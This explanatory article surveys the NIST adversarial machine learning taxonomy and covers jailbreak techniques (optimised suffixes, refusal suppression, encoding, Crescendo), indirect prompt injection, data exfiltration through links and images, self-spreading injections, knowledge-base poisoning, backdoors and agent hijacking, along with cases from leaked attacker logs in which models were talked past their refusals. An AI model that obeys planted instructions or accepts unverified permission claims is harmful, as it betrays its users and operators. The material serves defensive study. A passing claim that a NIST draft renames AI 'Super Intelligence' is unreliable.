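# The NIST taxonomy of attacks on generative AI: prompt injection, jailbreaks and misuse

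## The NIST report and how it sorts attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data, and of the defences against them. An attacker may slip false examples into a model's training data, or word a request so that a chatbot gives an answer its maker meant to block. Machine-learning researchers and security engineers often have different names for the same attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on a common vocabulary since 2019. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2e2025, or "the 2025 report" for short).

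Apostol Vassilev, the first author, works in NIST's Computer Security Division. A workshop agenda (NIST, 2026) lists him on the panel about the agency's work on adversarial machine learning. His five co-authors in 2025 were Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST.

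Vassilev and colleagues define a set of terms for attacks on AI systems and survey published countermeasures for each class of attack. They describe the report as voluntary guidance without legal force, and as groundwork for later standards and practice guides. They leave out ordinary break-ins to the computers that an AI system runs on, which older security taxonomies cover, and they don't advise organisations on how much risk to accept. They also don't try to cover all the research, since by July 2024 a single preprint server held more than 11,354 papers on the subject posted since 2021. In a post on Cisco's blog, Anderson wrote that the obvious use of a taxonomy is to organise "our understanding of attack methods, capabilities, and objectives", and that over time it can also improve communication in a field that moves very quickly.

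### The editions

Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in the draft *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorted the field into attacks, defences and consequences, to match the way security staff assess risk. Most of the research available to them concerned image classifiers, and their scheme didn't cover prompts. NIST never finalised the draft. It withdrew it on 8 March 2023 and on the same day published a replacement, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Oprea and Vassilev (2023). They organised theirs around evasion (altering an input so that a model misreads it), poisoning (tampering with the training) and attacks on privacy. The introduction mentioned language models, but no section was devoted to them. Oprea and Vassilev took comments until 30 September 2023, and asked the public, among other things, whether any new terminology needed standardising.

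Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), now including Fordyce and Anderson, published the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* in January 2024. According to Cisco's blog, it was still mainly about predictive AI, but it included a preliminary outline of attacks on generative AI and a fourth attacker goal, then called "abuse" and now called "misuse". NIST (2025) replaced it with a new report on 24 March 2025, which it planned to update every year. According to NIST, the main changes were a restructured section on generative AI and an index of attacks.

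The next edition came nearly twenty months later and is still a draft. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin (2026) published a new version of *Adversarial Machine Learning* as NIST SP 2400-102e2026 (the 2026 draft), with comments open until 18 December 2026. NIST (2026) announced a focus on agents and a second index for attacks on them. The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", short for "Super Intelligence". The subject is the same, since the abstract otherwise matches the 2025 abstract almost sentence for sentence. The 2025 definitions remain current until NIST finishes the draft.

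### What a language model reads

Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input. Generative AI produces text, images or other media that resemble its training data. Most of the attacks on generative AI in the 2025 report concern large language models. These models generate text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, choosing each token based on the text that precedes it, which is called the context.

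Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the idea with an assistant that answers questions about company finances. Its context begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, here to be a helpful and concise financial assistant. The conversation follows. A user has asked for ACME's net income in the first quarter of 2020, and the assistant has answered $2.5 billion, down from $3.6 billion a year earlier. The user now asks for the operating cash flow. The system searches a store of documents, finds ACME's results announcement and financial report for the quarter, and adds both to the context before the model replies. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a developer update the information the assistant uses by changing the documents, without retraining the model.

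An agent is software that prompts a model repeatedly. In each round, the model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running code. The software then uses a tool to carry out the action and adds the result to the context for the next round.

The developer's instructions, the user's question and the company's filing reach the model as one run of text, and nothing in the format forces the model to treat the filing only as data. If someone has written an instruction into the filing, the model may follow it. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for something like a name, and the database runs them. They trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this mixing of instructions and data.

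### Four goals and four capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of system, the stage at which the attack comes (training or deployment), the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities, and the attacker's knowledge. Knowledge runs from white-box, where the attacker knows everything down to the model's parameters, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing. Goals and capabilities do most of the sorting. The goals are these:

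- Availability breakdown: the attacker disrupts the ability of other users or processes to get timely and reliable access to the system's outputs or functions.
- Integrity violation: the attacker forces the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to produce outputs that serve the attacker's own.
- Privacy compromise: the attacker gains unauthorised access to restricted or proprietary information that is part of the system. This covers the training data, the model's weights (its learned parameters) and architecture, and sensitive material that the model can look up, such as a RAG database.
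- Misuse enablement: the attacker gets round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, for example restrictions meant to prevent outputs that could harm other people.

The report uses "privacy" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, to include the theft of a company's model weights. In 2019, Tabassi and colleagues instead used "confidentiality" as the general term and "privacy" for the special case of personal information. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the more common term in security, but they follow the usage of machine-learning research. Misuse differs from the other goals because the system may be working perfectly well, but for a purpose its owner has prohibited. The definition covers any such purpose. The same techniques tend to work whatever the owner has forbidden, so the report can classify them without listing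 forbidden uses.

The capabilities describe what the attacker can touch:

- Training data control: the attacker can insert or modify some or all of the training data.
- Query access: the attacker can send queries to a trained model and receive its outputs. Some services also let users adjust the randomness of the output or see the probabilities behind it, which gives an attacker more to work with.
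- Resource control: the attacker can alter one or more outside resources that the model reads while in use, such as documents or web pages.
- Model control: the attacker can change the model's parameters, either because the weights are public or because the provider offers fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data).

A direct prompting attack comes from the system's primary user and needs only query access. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the model will read, which requires resource control. Prompt injection in general is any attack that exploits the way a system joins untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the developer.

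The index gives every attack an identifier beginning with NISTAML, so .013 below means NISTAML.013. The goals and classes in the table come from the index and the text on generative AI, and the capabilities follow from the definitions above. "Text" marks a class that the index does not list under that goal. A dash means neither source gives a separate class.

| Goal | Training data control | Query access | Resource control | Model control |
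|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown (.01) | Data poisoning (.013) | Prompt injection by the user (.018) | Indirect prompt injection (.015); availability attacks by that route (.016, text), including time-consuming background tasks (.017, text) | – |
| Integrity violation (.02) | Data poisoning (.013); backdoor poisoning (.023); targeted poisoning (.024) | Prompt injection by the user (.018) | Indirect prompt injection (.015); misaligned outputs (.027) | Model poisoning (.051, text) |
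| Privacy compromise (.03) | Backdoor poisoning (.023); training data attacks (.037) | Prompt injection by the user (.018); membership inference (.033); prompt extraction (.035); data extraction (.038); model extraction (text) | Indirect prompt injection (.015); leaking information from user interactions (.036); compromising connected resources (.039) | Extraction of personal data through a fine-tuning service (text, no identifier) |
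| Misuse enablement (.04) | Backdoor that works as a universal jailbreak (.023, text) | Prompt injection by the user, including jailbreaks (.018) | – | Fine-tuning circumvention (text, no identifier) |

Backdoor poisoning trains a hidden trigger into a model, while targeted poisoning changes its behaviour on a few chosen inputs. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. Model extraction recovers details of the model's architecture or parameters from its answers, and fine-tuning circumvention removes a model's refusals through further training.

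Prompt injection by the user appears in every row because the term describes a method of attack, and the same method can serve different goals. A prompt that makes a model ignore its developer's instructions may get it to produce forbidden text, reveal those instructions or send a harmful command to a database behind the application. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately repeat such classes in Figure 2, their diagram of generative attacks, which has a circle for each goal, with capabilities around the rim and attack classes attached to them. A single attack can also serve two goals. They describe a "blend" of integrity and privacy attacks in which planted instructions make a chatbot get personal information out of its user and then pass it on.

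Much of the scheme comes from the report's part on predictive AI. Availability, integrity and privacy carry over as goals, along with the scale of attacker knowledge and attack classes such as data poisoning, model poisoning and model extraction. Of the six attacker capabilities in that part, training data control, model control and query access remain, while those concerning test inputs, source code and training labels drop out. Resource control is new, though it resembles the old control of test inputs, where an attacker altered an image that a classifier was about to process. The main difference is that an altered web page can contain instructions. Misuse enablement is also new, probably because an image classifier has few dangerous outputs to unlock.

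The financial assistant shows how the sorting works. One attack for each goal might run as follows:

- Availability: an outsider plants a line in a document that the assistant retrieves, telling the model to work through a long and pointless task before it answers (resource control).
- Integrity: an outsider gets a doctored filing into the document store, and the assistant reports the wrong cash flow for ACME (resource control).
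- Privacy: a user coaxes the assistant into reciting its system prompt, or the full text of documents that the developer wanted it only to summarise (query access).
- Misuse: a user talks the assistant out of its restrictions and has it write a fraudulent investment pitch (query access).

The user is an honest victim in the cases of the planted line and the doctored filing, but the attacker in those of the recited prompt and the fraudulent pitch.

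### Supply-chain attacks

Developers of generative AI seldom make everything themselves. One organisation may gather the data, another train the model, and a third build the application. In a supply-chain attack (.05), the attacker tampers with something that one organisation supplies to another. These attacks have their own heading alongside the four goals. Figure 2 has no circle for them because, as Fordyce and Anderson explain on Cisco's blog, they are not a violation specific to a model.

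Data poisoning is easier when the data come from all over the internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, far too much for anyone to read through. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The later stages of training can also be attacked, since developers may collect example answers and ratings from large numbers of people. An attack can work even when a relatively small share of the data is poisoned. Poisoning can create a backdoor that works as a universal jailbreak, so that adding a certain word or phrase to a prompt makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The attacker plants the backdoor during training, then uses it through ordinary query access to misuse the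 model. Other poisoned models have garbled their summaries whenever a trigger phrase appeared, or suggested insecure code to programmers.

In model poisoning (.051), the attacker supplies the model. Many developers start from a model that someone else pre-trained, and a malicious supplier can build a backdoor into it. Further training does not always remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived a customer's fine-tuning, and other work in which they survived additional safety training.

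### Where the index, the figure and the text disagree

The identifiers are meant to let people refer to attacks precisely, but they do not yet do so for every attack. The clearest example is misuse, where the index lists only prompt injection (.018). Figure 2 includes jailbreaking and fine-tuning circumvention as attack classes, but neither has an identifier. The text describes a backdoor that works as a universal jailbreak, but the index lists no form of poisoning under misuse. An analyst who logged incidents by number would have to record both a jailbreak and an injected database command as .018, and would have no number for a model whose refusals had been removed by fine-tuning.

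Another problem with the number .018 is that the index calls it "prompt injection", but in the text it heads the section on direct prompting attacks. The report's glossary defines these as different things. Prompt injection includes the indirect kind, which has its own number, .015. A direct prompting attack need not involve injection, since a user can attack a model that has no developer's prompt to override. Vassilev and colleagues also list different goals in the two places, with misuse, privacy and integrity in the text and availability added in the index.

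Two identifiers, .016 for availability attacks through indirect injection and .017 for time-consuming background tasks, appear in the text but not in the index. Figure 2 has a class labelled "increased computation", which is probably .017 under another name. The index assigns .037 to "training data attacks" under privacy, but the paragraph with that number in the text is about data poisoning and model poisoning and does not mention privacy. The text puts data poisoning under supply-chain attacks, while the index lists only model poisoning there. Model extraction appears in the figure and in the text on generative AI, but its number (.031) appears only in the predictive half of the index. The numbers look hierarchical, with .013 inside .01, but .013 is also listed under integrity, so a reader cannot infer an attack's goal from its number.

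NIST has acknowledged one error in the report by Vassilev and colleagues. A notice posted on the report's web page on 3 June 2025 places the error on page x, without describing it, and says NIST intends to correct it in a future revision. Page x contains the predictive half of the index and the availability entries for generative AI, so the missing .016 and .017 belong there and may be the error NIST means. The only entry under misuse is on page xi. For now, anyone who cites the taxonomy in an incident report or a contract would do well to write out the attack's name and the attacker's goal next to the number.

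## Direct prompting attacks, jailbreaks and misuse

### Three overlapping terms

Direct prompting attacks are those made by the system's own user. Vassilev and colleagues define two narrower terms within this category. Direct prompt injection exploits the fact that the system joins the user's text to a more trusted prompt, usually the system prompt. A jailbreak is meant to get around restrictions on the model's outputs, such as its refusals.

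Neither category contains the other. One definition concerns the method and the other the purpose, so a single attack can meet both. Suppose the developer of the financial assistant writes a ban on investment advice into the system prompt. A user who talks the assistant into recommending a share has carried out a direct prompt injection and a jailbreak at once. Other cases are less tidy:

| Case | Direct prompting attack? | Direct prompt injection? | Jailbreak? |
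|---|---|---|---|
| User gets a forbidden answer from a model with no system prompt | Yes | No | Yes |
| User extracts a system prompt that the developer never told the model to hide | Yes | Arguably | No |
| User extracts a system prompt that includes an order to keep it secret | Yes | Yes | Yes, read literally |
| Outsider's web page carries jailbreak wording | No | No | Not by the glossary, but the text uses the word |

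With no system prompt, the restrictions come from the model's safety training and the context holds no trusted text for the user to exploit, so the attack is a jailbreak without injection. Extracting a system prompt is mainly a privacy attack, which the glossary calls prompt extraction. If the developer has forbidden the model to reveal the prompt, extraction also fits the definition of a jailbreak, which covers any restriction on outputs, though few people would use the word that way.

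Vassilev and colleagues use "jailbreak" inconsistently. In their glossary, a jailbreak has to come from the primary user, but they also list "jailbreaking" among the techniques of indirect prompt injection, where an outsider uses it to replace the developer's instructions. The term seems to refer to a kind of attack in the glossary and, in the later passage, to a kind of wording that works no matter who supplies it. "Indirect prompt injection using a jailbreak technique" would be a clearer description of the second case.

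An attack is harder to classify when a user puts the wording on their own web page and asks the model to open it. This would count as indirect injection under the glossary, which defines the term as injection through a resource, but not under the main text, where the injection must come from a third party.

### Other ways of drawing the line

Much of the argument over these terms goes back to Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. When NIST published the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy, Willison (2024) wrote that the taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. That March, Willison (2024) wrote a post on the difference. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a post on another blog, quotes his definitions. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to the developer's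 trusted prompt. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. Willison says an attack is prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text are joined.

Schulhoff (2024) also separated jailbreaking from prompt injection. He wrote in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind.

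The 2025 report is closer to Willison than its predecessor was. Its glossary defines prompt injection by the same joining of text, and it classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks rather than prompt injection. But if a user gets past the ban on investment advice, Vassilev and colleagues still call it a jailbreak, while Willison calls it only prompt injection because the ban was in the application's prompt and not in the model.

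OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list for language-model applications (entry LLM01), according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* also describes OWASP as grouping the two. Pillar Security attributes the same view to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, but this is doubtful because ATLAS has had separate entries for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

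The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) introduced a new taxonomy on the grounds that ATLAS, NIST and OWASP each covered only part of the field. Its first version had separate objectives for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Nine months later, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announced that the two objectives would be merged. Cisco reasoned that researchers would probably disagree on how to label the hardest attacks, and that detectors trained on overlapping labels become less reliable. Lower levels of the taxonomy still record where the input came from and which defences apply.

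Cisco's choice makes sense for building a detector, because the text it has to classify is much the same in both kinds of attack. Willison's is more useful for deciding what to fix, because an application developer can move a rule from the prompt into ordinary code but usually can't retrain the model.

### How the techniques work

Vassilev and colleagues, focusing on misuse, sort direct prompting techniques into three families. The first uses optimisation. Let *x* be a forbidden request, *s* a string that the attacker adds to it, and *y* an agreeable opening such as "Sure". The attacker searches for the *s* that maximises *P*(*y* | *x*, *s*), the probability that the model begins its answer with *y*. The opening matters because the model generates each token based on the ones before it, and a refusal rarely follows an agreeable opening.

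An attacker with the model's weights can calculate gradients that indicate how to change *s* to raise the probability. Without the weights, the attacker can try random changes or develop the attack on a substitute model. To keep *s* from standing out as gibberish, some attackers also require it to have low perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict the text well.

An attacker who optimises one string over many requests can produce a universal trigger, which works whatever the request. Vassilev and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues (2023), who found that such triggers transfer to other models. An attacker can therefore develop a string on a model with public weights and use it against a closed one. The triggers probably transfer because developers train their models on similar text and in similar ways.

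People write the second family of attacks by hand, and these exploit two different weaknesses. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and also to refuse some of them, and the attacker sets these aims against each other:

- Prefix injection tells the model to open with an agreeable phrase, much as the optimised strings do.
- Refusal suppression tells it not to use the language of refusal, which leaves compliant answers more likely.
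- Style injection demands, say, very simple or unprofessional language, because refusals usually come in professional prose.
- Role-play gives the model a character whose behaviour conflicts with its restrictions.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read far more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so attackers look for a form that the model understands but doesn't associate with refusal. They may encode the request in Base64 or Morse code, swap words for synonyms, split a sensitive word into pieces, or translate the whole prompt into a less common language. Greater capability can make this worse, because safety training must also cover each additional cipher the model can read.

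In the third family, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge model scores the answer for harmfulness. The attacker model then uses the score to revise its prompt, and the loop repeats with no human involved. If the judge is good enough, a developer can also use the scores as a reward to train the attacker model. The method needs only query access to each model, and its prompts may transfer to other closed models.

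The Crescendo attack extends this over several turns, starting with harmless-looking questions and moving gradually towards the forbidden one, adapting to each answer. Its inventors first did this by hand, then had another language model write the questions. The method probably works because each request is only a small step from what the model has already written. Single-prompt tests can't detect this weakness. Network World's *Cisco research finds standard AI safety benchmarks miss the real threat* (2026) reports that Cisco ran single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models and concluded that published benchmarks may systematically understate the threat.

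Willison describes a study that suggests a cause common to these families, "role confusion", in which a model judges who wrote a text partly by its style. In one example, the attacker's text states an invented policy that permits drug-making advice on an absurd condition, and models such as gpt-oss-20b can treat it as authoritative. When the researchers reworded such texts to look less like the format expected of a given role, while keeping the meaning the same to a human reader, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. If this is right, some jailbreaks succeed more because they resemble text from a trusted source than because of what they request.

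### What attackers do in practice

Real attackers may not need such elaborate techniques. Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, studied prompt logs and related files from computers running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reported in August 2026 that most of these hackers got models to comply without sophisticated encoding or trickery.

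Attackers often just claimed to own the equipment they were targeting. Others called the work a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to report flaws) or a capture-the-flag exercise (a hacking competition). Some split a risky job across several sessions and files, so that no single request looked dangerous. The operators of a toolkit named Hephaestus divided whole intrusions among more than a dozen agents and described each task in neutral verbs. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

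In one case, a man running a bulk-mail operation asked a model whether it was legal. The model called his plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up with his site. He replied that they were old users of his. The model accepted this without evidence, reversed its assessment and invented an innocent explanation for dataset names that pointed to other companies.

A Russian-speaking fraudster wrote into the model's stored memory that all targets were "pre-approved" and that it should not raise ethical objections, so he didn't have to repeat the argument in each session. Like the attack through the user's own web page, this is hard to classify as direct or indirect, because the primary user attacks through stored text that the model reads later.

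Models refused some requests, but inconsistently. One user said he was testing his home network, and a model helped him build tools for flooding websites with traffic. It began to object when the conversation turned to Android TVs, nearly 2,000 of which he seemed to control, but it had already delivered the basic tools. Another user was refused when he tried to run an exploit against a live website, but he got help with password attacks by briefly claiming that a site or server was his own. One log recorded about 1.9 million candidate passwords, none of which worked.

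False claims of permission fit the NIST families poorly, because they don't disguise the request and needn't ask the model to adopt a persona. The closest match is competing objectives, since the model has to serve legitimate security testers while refusing criminals. But the attacker mainly exploits the model's inability to check the claim, which would make the request acceptable if it were true.

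Cisco Talos doesn't give the number of logs or attackers, so readers can't calculate a success rate from its findings. People who leave their logs exposed may also be less careful than other attackers, although some in the collection were highly skilled. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* describes jailbreaks turning into repeatable workflows, with obfuscation, switching between models and automatic retries. Both accounts could be accurate, since Bitsight draws on jailbreak communities and underground markets, where people have reason to share elaborate methods.

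### Misuse enablement

The other three attacker goals harm the system's operator or its users. Misuse often harms someone outside the system, such as the owner of a server that the user wants to break into, which is a good reason to make it a fourth goal. But Vassilev and colleagues define misuse as getting around technical restrictions, whether or not it causes harm. These restrictions are defences such as system prompts and safety training, so breaking a ban that appears only in the terms of service doesn't count as misuse.

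The January 2024 edition called the fourth goal "abuse", which suggested a harmful use of the system. The word is still a keyword in the 2025 report and in the 2026 draft by Vassilev and colleagues. On Cisco's blog, Fordyce and Anderson explain the newer term, "misuse violations", as repurposing a model's capabilities to further an adversary's malicious objectives. Their explanation is broader than the 2025 definition because someone can repurpose a model that has no restrictions. The 2025 definition gives an analyst something more definite to check.

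The taxonomy also leaves out many harmful uses. A fraudster who asks for a polite email about an overdue invoice may meet no restriction, in which case the request is not an attack under the taxonomy, however many people the email deceives. The Hephaestus operators' requests probably do count as attacks, because the operators worded them to avoid refusals. But someone else could send one of the same neutral requests innocently, and a log may not record the difference in intention.

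The taxonomy also doesn't cover the misuse of models that have no restrictions. One Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos study spent a long time trying to get a restricted model to probe apps on Telegram, then switched to an "uncensored" one, which did the work quickly. The operation later copied a database with over 1,300 users. Only the attempts on the first model count as attempted misuse enablement, so incident statistics based on the taxonomy would miss the successful use of the second.

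The uncensored model may itself be the product of fine-tuning circumvention. Safety training curbs harmful outputs but can leave the underlying capabilities in place, and further training on examples of compliance can make the model produce those outputs again when asked directly.

Under the definition, removing the model's refusals counts as enabling misuse, but downloading the altered model does not, because there is no restriction left to circumvent. It is also unclear who owns a "system" built on downloaded weights. If the owner is the person running it, someone who removes the refusals from their own copy has only changed their own settings. Vassilev and colleagues must mean the original developer's restrictions, since they list openly accessible weights as one route to fine-tuning circumvention.

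### Information extraction

The same prompting techniques can also extract information from a system. Vassilev and colleagues describe three targets: the training data, the context and the model itself. Their March 2025 report takes its figures from earlier research on models that are now old.

A language model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them when a prompt supplies the words that came before. Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated this in practice by planting "canaries", artificial and easily recognised pieces of text, in the training data and then extracting them. They measured memorisation with a metric called exposure. Later researchers prompted GPT-2 with many different openings and used membership inference to work out which passages in its outputs came from the training data.

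Some models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though they could attach an address to the wrong person. The more an attacker already knows, the more they can extract. Researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles one by one, starting from a single sentence. Larger models are more likely to reproduce text exactly. Access to fine-tuning also increases the risk. One attack used it to recover personal data from pre-training, though this goes beyond direct prompting.

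An attacker can sometimes extract prompts and other context just by asking for them. Zhang and Ippolito (2023) used a small, fixed set of queries, such as requests to repeat the conversation, and recovered more than 60% of prompts for some pairs of model and dataset. The same approach works on documents and database rows that a RAG system has retrieved. Vassilev and colleagues also include PromptStealer, which reconstructs the prompt behind an AI-generated picture by using one model to caption the subject and another to identify stylistic terms. PromptStealer fits oddly in a section on direct prompting, since the attacker can work from a finished picture without prompting the model that made it.

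An attacker can also extract part of the model itself. The final layer of a language model multiplies an internal vector *h*, with *d* entries, by a matrix *W* to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Although the vocabulary may have many thousands of tokens, the score vectors *Wh* all lie in a space of at most *d* dimensions. An attacker who recovers enough of these vectors can count the dimensions and so learn *d*, the model's hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues used this method to obtain previously unknown hidden dimensions from commercial models. They also recovered the matrix up to symmetries, meaning that several equivalent versions would give the same outputs.

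In their section on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that extracting a model exactly is impossible, and that even building a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general. An attacker can still use partial knowledge of a model's architecture and weights to move from black-box guessing towards more powerful white-box attacks.

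## Indirect prompt injection in retrieval systems and agents

An outsider can carry out indirect prompt injection without interacting with the application, by controlling a web page, document or email that the model will read. This works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the victim is often the user, who may have asked only for a summary.

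*SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. That rate is low for the web as a whole, but attackers can choose pages that agents are likely to visit. The survey also cites a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

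### Availability, integrity and privacy

Availability attacks (.016) make the whole system useless or disable part of it. In a time-consuming background task (.017), the attacker plants an instruction for the model to do something long, such as repeating a step in a loop, before it answers the user. The instruction can be very short, so the attack takes almost no effort. In another kind of attack, the planted instruction forbids the model to use a certain tool. A chatbot that follows it will stop searching the web, for example, even though its search tool still works. A third kind spoils the output. For example, the model may swap letters for look-alike characters, which breaks any later program that relies on the text, or start each sentence with the end-of-text marker, which leaves the user with an empty reply.

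Integrity attacks (.027, "misaligned outputs") are harder to notice because the answer can look normal. Researchers have made models summarise sources wrongly, repeat information chosen by the attacker, and hide particular sources. A criminal could use the same methods to recommend a fraudulent product or send people to a fake login page. If the model runs an agent, the attacker can hijack the agent to carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's, or alongside it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

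In a privacy attack, the model has to obtain the information and then get it to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two ways of obtaining it. The model may take it from something it can already access, such as a mailbox (.039, "compromising connected resources"), or it may persuade the user to reveal it (.036, "leaking information from user interactions"). There are several ways to send it out:

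- Email: the model forwards messages to the attacker's inbox.
- Links: the model adds the information to the end of a web address and opens it, and the attacker's server records the full address. The model can also show the link to the user and suggest a visit.
- Images: the model includes an image in its reply, with the information in the image's address. The application may load the image automatically, in which case the user doesn't have to click on anything.

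Blocking these routes is difficult. Anthropic allowed Claude's page-reading tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which stopped it from adding private data to an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had opened, as Willison explained in July 2026. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter and a notice telling AI assistants to spell out the user's name by following the links. The order of the visits revealed the name, and Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

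### Hidden, multi-stage and self-spreading injections

Attackers can hide an injection in a part of a web page that people don't see, or encode it and tell the model to decode it. In a multi-stage injection, the first text only sends the model to another resource with further instructions. The first page then contains little for a filter to detect, and the attacker can change the later instructions at any time.

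Self-spreading injections make the model copy the attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that tells an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts. Håkon Måløy demonstrated a version for Microsoft Word in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026). As Willison describes it, the attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later gives to Microsoft's Copilot assistant as source material. Copilot may then alter the new document and copy the hidden instructions into it. Anyone who uses the new document as a source can spread them further, so deleting the original doesn't end the attack. Måløy gave Microsoft 90 days before publishing, later extended to 144, but there was still no mitigation for the whole class of attack when the post came out.

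### Poisoning a knowledge base

The document store of a RAG system is often called its knowledge base. Poisoning it requires resource control and affects the system while it is in use, whereas poisoning the training data changes the model's weights.

A forged ACME filing in the financial assistant's document store affects only the answers for which the system retrieves it. Once the operator deletes the filing, it no longer affects new conversations. If the forgery had been part of the training data, the model could repeat the false figure without looking anything up, and deleting the file would not help.

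A poisoned document can only affect an answer if the system retrieves it. Search systems usually rank documents by how closely they match the question, so the attacker has to write something that ranks highly and also steers the answer. PoisonedRAG, an early demonstration, showed that an attacker could poison a knowledge base to get chosen answers to chosen questions. Phantom, a later optimisation framework, showed that a single document could serve several goals. Neural Exec automatically generates trigger strings that can survive when the system cuts documents into chunks and filters them before the model reads them.

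Vassilev and colleagues list knowledge-base poisoning as a technique of indirect prompt injection. The fit is slightly awkward because a forged filing may contain a false number and no instructions. Their glossary uses the term untrusted input, which is broad enough to include such a filing, but a filter that looks for instructions would not detect it.

### What agents add

The 2025 report has less than a page on agents. Vassilev and colleagues write that agents are vulnerable to many of the same attacks as other generative systems, and that their tools add further risks. For example, an attacker could get an agent to run malicious code or send out data from its environment. They describe research on agent security as still at an early stage.

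Researchers have since documented many attacks on real products. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) analyses six, which show how tools, memory and repeated steps each add to the risk.

When an agent has tools, an attacker can use its permissions through injected instructions. In one case, an attacker posted a bug report in a public GitHub repository, and a user asked an agent to deal with it. Instructions in the report made the agent collect information from the user's private repositories, which the attacker could not access, and publish it in the public one. An attacker can also extract data through a model's text output, without the model calling a tool to send it. In another case, a poisoned spreadsheet made a model print a special sequence of characters containing customer data, and the Mac's Terminal program turned the sequence into a network request.

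An attack can persist across conversations if the assistant saves malicious instructions to its memory. In one case, a document about Albert Einstein contained instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarised the document correctly and asked whether the summary had been helpful. When the user answered, Copilot stored a malicious rule that affected later conversations. This resembles knowledge-base poisoning, except that the assistant writes the poisoned entry. The rule may later enter the context as trusted guidance, even though it came from a stranger's document.

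Because an agent works in repeated steps, an attacker has more than one chance to influence it and can split an attack into pieces. In one case, a web page contained instructions for Devin, a coding agent, to start a local web server that exposed its files and then visit a second page. The second page contained instructions to open the server to the internet and leak the address. A filter that checks each page separately may miss the combined attack.

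The 2025 index has no entry for any of this, so an analyst would have to record a hijacked agent under a general number such as .015 or .027. The 2026 draft has a separate index for agents, the "Agentic SI Attacks Taxonomy" index, which may fill this gap. NIST says it is meant to allow "fine-grain referencing".

Agents can also do harm without an attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so an agent obeying a planted instruction is a case of attack rather than a control incident. Investigators may need the full record of what the agent read to tell the two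 apart.

### Measuring the risk

Recent models resist many known injections. AgentDojo tests whether attacks placed in the data returned by an agent's tools can hijack the agent. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, with no added defence, on 40 AgentDojo office tasks, each paired with a randomly chosen attack. None of the attacks succeeded, and the model completed every task.

Chang and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rewrite the 40 cases. In the new versions, the injection took effect only under a stated condition, stayed on the subject of the user's task, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. For example, an injection might alter the amount on an invoice that the user wants summarised. The attack success rate rose to 17.5% (seven of 40 cases). The sample is small, and they chose Luna partly because it did so well on the original cases, which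 probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, a model with an attack success rate of zero on a well-known benchmark can be vulnerable to attacks that the benchmark leaves out.

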